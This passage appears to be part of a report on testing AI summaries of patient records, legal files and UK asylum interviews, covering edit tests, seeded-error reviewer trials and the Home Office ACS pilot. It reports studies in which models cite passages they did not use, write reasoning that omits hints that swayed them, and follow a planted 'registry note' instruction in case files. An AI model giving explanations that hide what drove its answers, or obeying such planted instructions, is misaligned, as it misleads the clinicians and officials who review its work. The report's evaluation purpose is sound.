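Suppose a hospital takes ten summaries containing 50 claims, each linked to one passage. Staff check whether each passage supports its claim, then run an edit test on the claims that are supported.

| | Medicines | Diagnoses | Test results | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Linked passage exists | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Passage supports the claim | 15 | 19 | 15 | 49 |
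| New summary follows the edit | 4 | 17 | 13 | 34 |
| New summary repeats the original | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| New summary does neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Citation precision and recall are both 98%, but 12 of the 46 claims with a clear result (26%) did not depend on the record. The 95% interval for that share is about 16% to 40%, and the true uncertainty is greater because errors tend to occur together within a summary.

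Ten of the 12 failures concern medicines. The system seems to infer the treatment from the diagnosis and then link to a matching entry. Its claims were true because these patients had received the usual treatment. The edit test shows what the system would write about a patient who had not received that treatment.

### Citations that follow matching words

The experiments on citations mostly use short factual questions. Wallat and colleagues planted words from an answer in other documents to see whether the model would cite those documents instead. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman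 cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

When words were planted in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. On a set that used other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. The rate depends on the material, so none of these figures can replace a test on patient records.

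Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before the planting. Counting only citations for the targeted claim lowered the rate to 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for passages of this type, without such a control.

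Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more benign explanation for these results. The passage contains the planted words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that citations can follow matching words, but it is weaker evidence that the answers came from the model's memory.

In the study, three versions of the model had extra training that rewarded correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the original. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. A vendor's claim that a new version is more accurate is therefore not evidence that its links have improved.

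### Answers that ignore an edited passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model's claims depend on the passages it retrieves. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in those passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate although it was not the largest model, so size alone does not explain the differences. All six models are small by current standards, and Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the trend continues in larger ones.

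Answers from memory looked as well sourced as the others. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation. An entailment model that checked claims against the passages did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from the other claims.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how models choose citations, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is persuasive for ordinary use, where a check for support has nothing to detect. But it doesn't fully explain their own result. After the edit, the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory and the entailment model still missed it, so part of the failure was that the entailment model couldn't detect a changed date.

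The risk was greatest for facts the model could give correctly without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B's answers did not reflect the edit in 13.2% of these cases, compared with 2.9% of cases where it could not give the right value unaided. A model is unlikely to have learned a particular patient's history in training, but it has learned what doctors usually do after a bleed. Edit tests should therefore concentrate on statements that match usual practice.

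### Reasons that leave out the cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that a hidden cue could sway a model's answer without appearing in the reasoning it wrote. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put six types of hint into exam questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up study. The models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?*

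A medical version gave similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

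The hint in that study was a direct instruction, unlike anything in a normal patient record, but a referral letter may state a colleague's suspected diagnosis just as firmly. If that diagnosis influences what the summary emphasises, the model's explanation may omit that influence.

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still accurately report other facts that influenced the model's answer. Researchers disagree about how much a cue test can establish. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A failed cue test is still good evidence that the explanation is incomplete, which is reason enough not to use it as an audit record.

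### The few tests on medical and legal text

No study in this section tested whether statements in a summary of a patient's record or a legal file depended on the passages linked to them. The closest tests use exam questions, legal verdicts and contracts.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a review from October 2026, calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation. It identifies one direct test, in which Afolabi and colleagues added hints and also removed the content of each stated reasoning step from the question, one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

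They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and interpret this as evidence that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But the models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on very few cases. Overall accuracy fell slightly, by one to five percentage points. The 10% figure is more informative, though a step may matter without being indispensable if another step repeats its content.

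*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) edited questions from four medical benchmarks and tested 14 models. After 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after nearly all of these edits, but a doctor reading the reasoning would not have learned of the changed fact. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed text from clinical questions to test whether the concepts a model cites affect its answer, and concluded that accuracy is a misleading guide to faithfulness.

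In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven models to name the legal authority behind each verdict. They then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same.

| Material | How often the verdict or answer changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing the holding of a US precedent | 0% to 21.7% |
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | 30.0% to 76.7% |
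| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3% to 50.0% |

The models named the correct authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, so a correct legal reference was a poor guide to what the verdict depended on. However, some verdicts did not need to change, because the same facts may violate neither of two treaty articles. Sadhu and colleagues regard a narrower set of cases, in which the correct answers differ, as the fairer test. For the US precedents, they replaced only the case name, so the surrounding text could still indicate the same holding. Each result is also based on about 30 cases per model and comparison.

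Some of the changes were noise, since rewording a question about human rights without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts. In another experiment, the researchers hid a false "registry note" with an instruction to find a violation in the case facts. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, although some would have given it anyway. An authority that summarises documents from outside parties should include such a note in its cue tests.

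### Model judges that justify their verdicts

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether labels unrelated to the text could influence the verdicts and written reasons of five small open models that judged summaries. In most experiments, one model had written two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers labelled one paraphrase as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then varied the labels without changing the text.

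When asked for a direct verdict without labels, the judges almost never called the two paraphrases equal. When they first saw false labels and then the true ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Their explanations changed considerably even when the verdict did not.

A stricter procedure reduced the problem. The judges first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, and could not change them afterwards. They then scored the summaries from those notes alone. After seeing the true labels, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Part of this improvement probably came from more ties, since these judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal without labels.

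The researchers gave no confidence intervals and did not test larger models as judges or clinical summaries. A hospital comparing products can still easily copy their precautions by hiding the vendors' names from the judge, swapping the order of the summaries and requiring quotations before the verdict. If the result changes with the order or a label, the judge's written reasons are no basis for choosing a product.

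### What can distort a test

The greatest difficulty with patient records is that they repeat facts, and a deletion or edit that misses one copy can give the wrong result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the original date in a title and appear to be relying on memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. In a hospital file, the tester also has to check problem lists, clinic letters and file names for copies.

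*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for language models, which may refuse to answer when the text reads unnaturally or rely on what they learned in training. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second model to write more realistic edits, but *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that text written by a model may contain patterns that another model can exploit. A clinician can avoid that risk by making the edits for a small set of important facts.

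The model may also flag the edit as a possible error. The largest Qwen model often gave both the changed date and the one from its training, with a note that the source seemed wrong. A summary that reads "the record states that warfarin continued after the bleed; please check" should count as following the edit, and may even be the most useful one for the doctor.

Different methods can also classify the same claim differently. Abbas and colleagues used leave-one-out scores to separate claims that ignored an edit from claims that followed it. Given one claim of each kind, the scores ranked the pair correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the edit test determined which rankings counted as correct, this shows that the methods disagree, but not which is right. The size of the edit also affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B ignored 4.6% of edits that moved a date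 by two to five years and 16.3% of those that moved it by more than a century.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone, so researchers must look inside the model. Most hospitals cannot do that, but they can still use an edit test to see how the product behaves when the record changes, even if the internal cause remains unknown.

None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. A hospital can set its own, and should be strictest about facts that could cause serious harm if misstated. For example, it might require no ignored edits among 60 claims about drugs that affect clotting. By the rule of three, the true rate of ignored edits in similar records would then probably be below 5%. The hospital should report unclear results separately, because leaving them out can make a system look better or worse than it is.

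### Does dependence matter if the support is real?

A doctor can reasonably object that the faithfulness of an explanation doesn't matter if the linked passage supports the statement and no later entry contradicts it. The doctor needs to know whether the patient takes warfarin, and can check that in the record however the model produced the statement. People also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards. A hospital with limited time might do better to check more summaries against their sources than to study what influenced the model.

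The objection holds for a single summary that someone has checked properly. It is weaker for later patients, because a model that fills in the usual treatment will be wrong when a patient's treatment is unusual. Suppose the model ignores the record for a share *g* of its medicine claims, and a share *u* of all its medicine claims concern unusual treatment. If whether it ignores the record is unrelated to whether the treatment is unusual, about *g* × *u* of its medicine claims will be wrong.

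In the example of 50 claims, *g* was 10 out of 14, or about 71%. If 5% of treatments are unusual, about 3.6% of the medicine claims will be wrong. In a specialist clinic where 40% are unusual, the figure rises to about 29%. The same summariser could pass a trial on a general ward but be dangerous in the clinic. A change in treatment guidelines could have a similar effect everywhere, because the model may keep filling in the old practice.

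An edit test also measures whether the summary is accurate, which the objection accepts as important. A summary that ignores an edit makes a false statement about the edited record, regardless of how one judges its link. The test therefore shows how the system handles unusual records before a real patient has one.

Reading a model's own reasons is a poor substitute for testing it on edited records. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used language models as readers and measured whether explanations helped them predict another model's answers to changed questions. The explanations helped weaker readers much more than stronger ones, which already predicted well without them. To find out what its summariser will write about a patient who stayed on warfarin after a bleed, a hospital can edit a test record and run the summariser on it in minutes.

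## Testing whether reviewers catch the errors

An edit test shows what a summariser will write about an unusual patient, but the reviewer determines whether a false line reaches that patient's next doctor. The rules for health and legal summaries give human review considerable weight, and vendors rely on it when they call their summaries drafts. This safeguard works only if reviewers are good at finding errors and actually do the review. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 article about trainee doctors who use AI scribes, finds that published studies establish neither, because they mostly measure documentation time and clinicians' workload.

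### How many errors get through

Two rates determine how many wrong summaries reach the next reader:

errors that get through = error rate × share missed

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries and 50 of them contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 60% of these, the other 20 get through.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors after a model improves. A better model might halve the error rate, from 50 wrong summaries to 25. If reviewers come to trust it and catch only 20% of the errors, 20 wrong summaries still get through. A hospital that changes its model should therefore measure both the error rate and the detection rate again.

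Source links can help reviewers catch one kind of error but make no difference for another. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong summaries contain an unsupported statement and 30 omit something material.

| | Unsupported statements missed (of 20) | Omissions missed (of 30) | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links: reviewers catch 60% of both | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Links: reviewers catch 90% of unsupported statements and 60% of omissions | 2 | 12 | 14 |
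| Links: reviewers catch 90% of unsupported statements and 40% of omissions | 2 | 18 | 20 |

In the last row, reviewers spend their time following links and browse the record less, so they notice fewer omissions. The links then have no overall benefit, but a test that counted only unsupported statements would show a large improvement.

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce themselves. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. JUCM reports that the notes written with drafts scored higher for correctness than those written without them (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5). But the edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34), so the physicians probably cut some useful details.

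### How to run a seeded-error trial

A seeded error is a mistake that testers put into a summary on purpose, so that they know what reviewers ought to find. A hospital could run a trial as follows:

1. Copy some closed cases into a test system, and have two clinicians correct the summaries.
2. Put a serious error into some of the summaries. Use the kinds of error that the product makes in practice, including omissions.
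3. Mix these with correct summaries, and give reviewers their usual number of cases and their usual time.
4. Randomly assign the reviewers to see no explanation, a faithful one or a misleading one.
5. Record whether the saved version still contains the error, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided about the patient, and which correct statements the reviewer changed.

Reviewers should know that some of their cases will be tests, but not which ones.

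Errors planted in a test should be modelled on real ones, which can be stranger than anything a tester would invent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, mention an audit of three commercial scribes, two of which recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. They also found that omissions are hard to plant. Of 1,791 facts in their clinical notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who deletes "warfarin stopped" from one line therefore has to check the rest of the summary for it. If the fact is still there, reviewers will be wrongly marked as having missed an omission.

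The explanations need as much care. If a tester types "on warfarin" into a summary by hand, no source link can faithfully explain the error, because the model didn't write it. The trial should instead use errors that the system made, with deletion tests to find out what each one depended on. For example, the tests might show that the model guessed "on warfarin" from the patient's atrial fibrillation.

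| Group | What reviewers see beside "on warfarin" |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing, but they can open the record |
| Faithful explanation | A link to the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation |
| Misleading explanation | A link to the admission medicines list, which a search found afterwards |

A clinician who follows the link to a heart diagnosis may realise that the statement does not come from a medicines entry. A clinician who follows the link to the admission list has a reason to stop checking. For an omission, the group given faithful explanations could see a list of documents that the model did not read, and the group given misleading ones could see a statement that the summary covers the whole record. If the two groups catch the same number of errors, faithful explanations are of little use to reviewers, though developers and auditors may still need them.

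The decision is a separate outcome because a reviewer may leave "on warfarin" in the text but still treat the patient correctly after seeing the doctors' later entry. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count both corrections and changes from right to wrong. In a trial of summaries, a fourth group deciding from the record alone would serve the same purpose.

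An immigration office could use the same design with interview transcripts. Testers would find summaries that left out the applicant's correction about detention, then record how many officials opened the transcript and how many refused the claim.

The main obstacle is the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of errors caught, each group needs about 150 seeded errors. If one summary in 20 contains an error, each group has to review about 3,000 summaries. Seeding errors in one summary in five reduces this to about 760, but reviewers who keep finding errors will probably become more alert than they are at work. The trial also needs many reviewers, because results from only three would mostly reflect their individual habits.

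### What happened when doctors reviewed AI drafts

In the seeded-error study closest to this design, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, so at most 35% caught it. If the same rate applied to the 50 wrong summaries in the example, reviewers would miss at least 32.

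*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics adds that all but one of them sent at least one reply with an error. Reviewers' impressions are therefore weak evidence of safety, and the same caution applies when caseworkers say that a summary did not influence them.

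The errors included factual mistakes and potentially harmful omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate, which is surprising if omissions are harder to notice. But there were only four errors, so the result could depend on which ones the researchers chose. A short reply is also easier to check for gaps than a summary of a long hospital stay.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a medRxiv preprint reporting a 2026 randomised trial that counted naturally occurring errors. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either documents that staff assembled from templates or documents that a language model drafted and doctors reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The doctors edited 48 of those drafts.

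| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught by the doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 61% to 93% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13% to 48% |

The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be easily explained by chance. An added statement matches nothing in the record, so a doctor who knows the patient may find it odd. A wrongly expanded abbreviation does match something. If a summary expands "MS" to multiple sclerosis when it meant mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), a doctor who glances at the record still sees the expected letters. A source link would lead to the same letters and might make the mistake more convincing.

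Twenty of these 44 errors stayed in the final documents. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, although by the rule of three the true rate of such discrepancies among AI-drafted records could still be about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital, and nearly a quarter of the randomised cases dropped out before the analysis. The trial also did not compare different explanations.

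Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave ten residents only ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit a summary. The residents in this New York pilot did not know whether AI or a physician had written the summary. Senior physicians later made 200 comparisons of the edited versions. They judged that the physician-written version had fewer false statements in 26% of comparisons and the AI-written version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete.

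Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors. Their raters compared only the edited versions, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing. The hospital added links from each fact to the clinical notes only after the study, so the results do not show whether the links help.

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors often alert the reader because the wrong word makes no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence.

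### Automation bias before language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Even careful people can develop this bias, because checking takes effort and someone who has seen a system give many correct answers has less and less reason to expect a wrong one.

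Dratsch and colleagues reproduced this in an experiment that the review describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
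|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists incorrectly rated more than half the mammograms for which they were given a wrong suggestion. These figures do not apply directly to summaries, because rating a mammogram requires judgment, whereas a clinician can look up whether the doctors stopped warfarin.

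Explanations can fail to help people recognise bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model for diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did not significantly reduce the drop. Some of those highlights were on irrelevant areas, so reviewers may miss a fault even when an explanation exposes it.

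The *PaperTrail* experiment showed that trust and reliance do not always rise together. A trial should therefore measure what reviewers do, and treat a trust questionnaire as background.

### The wrong draft in a London patient's record

A reviewer can also find an error and still let it through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though no doctor had ever diagnosed him with diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked at his record together.

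They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary left this out and described chest pain and breathlessness, probable angina from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called the incident "a one-off case of human error". A staff member who summarises records had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble said the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human must review every document before anyone files it. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human mistakes are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

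Noble is right that the reviewer could have stopped the error. But the employee's account is more useful for judging the system, because some reviewers will always be distracted, and the number of false entries they save depends on how many false drafts they receive. The practice would also have to compare other saved entries with the letters they summarise to find out whether the case was a one-off.

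In a trial where the reviewer marked errors, this one would have counted as caught, so the outcome has to be measured in the version saved to the record. The software could also prevent this slip by requiring confirmation before it saves an original draft that someone has begun to edit. Comparing the summary with a list of real hospitals would have flagged "Health Hospital" before anyone read it.

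### Does checking use up the time saved?

Checking everything against the source may use up all the time the summariser saves, but checking less lets errors through.

*CARE* (2026) presents a tool for flagging doubtful content. In a small study it reports, three clinicians took about eight seconds per source sentence to compare summaries with their sources and edit them. At that speed, checking and editing the summary of an admission with 580 source sentences, the average in the Stanford collection, would take about 77 minutes. A doctor who has treated the patient for a week would need less time, but few could reread every entry before each discharge.

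*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital that measured both time and quality. Seventeen physicians wrote a discharge summary and a referral for each of six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine worked without AI.

| | Discharge summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|
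| Time with AI draft compared with no AI | 59 seconds less (from 151 less to 32 more) | 53 seconds more (from 7 less to 113 more) |
| Quality out of 10: no AI | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality: unedited AI draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Quality: AI draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The brackets show 95% intervals, and neither difference in time was statistically significant. Together, the two documents took about six seconds less per patient with AI.

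Review clearly improved the drafts, and the edited referrals were significantly better than those physicians wrote alone. A hospital might reasonably pay for that improvement even if the tool saves no time. However, a single specialist rated all the documents for each case, the physicians' department had helped develop the tool, and nobody counted how many of the drafts' errors the physicians caught.

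Time savings are also uncertain in ordinary work, as the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries showed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of a live patient portal in which errors and unnecessary detail added to physicians' editing.

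Suppose that writing a summary takes ten minutes without AI, and that checking each of the 30 statements in an AI summary takes 20 seconds. A full check then also takes ten minutes, so using AI saves no time. Checking only ten statements saves more than six minutes, but if errors are spread evenly, two-thirds of the wrong statements get through even when the reviewer spots every error in those ten. These figures leave out the time needed to search for omissions.

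### Ways to check less

A hospital can have reviewers check only the ten statements where an error would do the most harm, starting with those about allergies, new diagnoses and drugs that affect clotting. If these statements contain 70% of the serious errors and reviewers find 90% of those, they catch 63% of all serious errors in a third of the time a full check takes. The 70% is an assumption that each hospital would have to replace with its own figure.

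To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a short list of candidates. Lin and colleagues report that two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's lists for 25 admissions, and both confirmed 71 of the 250 suggestions (28.4%). In 24 admissions, the list contained at least one omission that both confirmed. A list of that quality is probably worth a minute of a doctor's time, though the clinicians were assessing suggestions rather than reviewing summaries on a busy ward.

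*CARE* tested flags during review. All three clinicians covered more omissions with the flags, but the researchers counted any omission the tool flagged as covered and did not record whether the clinician accepted the flag. Stronger evidence is that all three also marked more true omissions themselves. The clinicians co-authored the paper, so the result needs repeating with other people.

Model judges cannot yet replace human reviewers. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs that were simply asked to look for problems, and none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. If 30 of 1,000 summaries had omissions, it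 would correctly flag about 11 summaries and falsely flag about 60, and reviewers might soon ignore it.

**Random double reading.** A second person can read a random sample of summaries after the first review. This catches few errors directly. If 20 wrong summaries get through and the second reader checks 5% of all summaries, they will find one on average. The main benefit is an estimate of how many errors the first reader misses, provided that the second reader cannot see the first one's corrections:

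total errors ≈ found by first reader × found by second reader ÷ found by both

If the first reader finds 12 errors in the sample, the second finds 10, and both find 6 of the same errors, the estimated total is 20, so the first reader catches about 60%. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Both readers will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

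Hospitals already sample notes in other ways. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%) for errors and potential harm. This shows that the workload is manageable, but such ratings do not measure how many errors the physicians missed.

**Showing the summary to the person concerned.** The London patient and his nurse recognised the false entry as soon as they saw it. A patient knows whether they have diabetes, and an asylum applicant knows whether the authorities detained them, so neither has to read the whole file to notice that the summary is wrong.

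This check can also miss errors. Patients cannot correct a test result that nobody has told them about, and the NHS employee in Nolan's report warned that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice a problem. In many emergencies, the summary cannot reach patients before someone acts on it. None of the trials described here tested this check. A hospital could test it by sending a random half of its patients their draft summaries, asking them to check the diagnoses and medicines, and then comparing the number of serious errors left in each group's final records.

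## Asylum interview summaries in the United Kingdom as a worked case

Since 27 April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims in the United Kingdom have had an AI tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), that summarises the applicant's interview. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested ACS in 2024 and published an evaluation, so outsiders can judge at least part of the evidence behind the tool.

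### What the tool does

Asylum applicants have a long interview in which they explain why they need protection. Staff usually record and transcribe it, and the applicant or their lawyer can obtain the recording and the transcript. A decision maker, who may not have conducted the interview, then grants or refuses the claim. Applicants can normally appeal to a tribunal against a refusal.

ACS uses a large language model to write a short summary of the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the summary as an aid that reduces decision makers' mental effort and helps them refamiliarise themselves with a case.

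The Home Office has not publicly named the model, as Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4, running on Microsoft's cloud platform. The group's later publications specify GPT-4o, a newer version. The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the instruction that tells the model how to summarise, citing cyber security and possible abuse. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool now in use is the one from the pilot.

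### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office ran the pilot in two decision-making units over two eight-week phases. Some decision makers received summaries, and a comparison group worked as usual.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June 2024 | September to October 2024 |
| Decision makers with summaries | 60 | 45 |
| Decision makers without summaries | 15 | 15 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%), left out of the analysis |

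Across both phases, participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office also interviewed 11 users after the second phase.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision maker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued without a summary.

Decision makers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average with summaries, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. In the survey, 77% of users said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The survey had 26 responses, so 23% is six people, and the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 11% to 42%.

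The summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. According to the Home Office, the designers left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved very little time because the references were missing.

### What the pilot could not show

The Home Office does not define accuracy. Its evaluation does not report the total number of summaries, give separate counts of false statements and omissions, or grade harm. A specialist who looked only for invented statements would have approved "denies detention", because the applicant did at first deny being detained.

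The specialists' checks are also open to some doubt. Technical specialists routinely score the quality of asylum decisions, and senior caseworkers check their work. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that only 28% of those checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilot. Scoring a decision is a different task from checking a summary, so this figure does not show how many faulty summaries the specialists missed.

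The specialists removed the worst summaries first, so all the other results apply only to the summaries that remained. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a decision maker receives an unchecked summary. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' own time.

The pilot relied on what participants reported about their own work, so it cannot show whether decision makers read the whole transcript. The time saving does not prove that they skipped parts, because they could read 50 pages in 49 minutes at about a minute a page, and knowing the outline of a claim may help them read faster.

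The Home Office checked for over-reliance by asking users about it. None of those interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decision or could do so, because it does not replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, given how many physicians considered AI drafts safe after missing errors in them. A summary can also influence a decision without replacing any stage. For example, a decision maker who has read "denies detention" may treat the later correction as a sign of lying.

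The Home Office acknowledges other limits. It did not choose the two units to be representative. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test every characteristic or to judge value for money.

### What does "sustained" mean?

To find out whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office reviewed a sample from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. The share of "sustained" decisions was similar in both groups, and none of the reasons for not sustaining a decision concerned the tool. The evaluation does not define "sustained" or give the sample size.

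Critics read the word differently. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, interprets the measure as whether similar proportions of decisions in each group reached the same outcome. That would compare the share of grants and refusals but would not show whether the decisions were right.

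The Calibre scale suggests another meaning. Tuckett gives its definitions and the results of routine checks, here for the year to March 2025.

| Score | Meaning | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| QS1 or QS2 | Minor errors at most | 51% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 19% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 7% |

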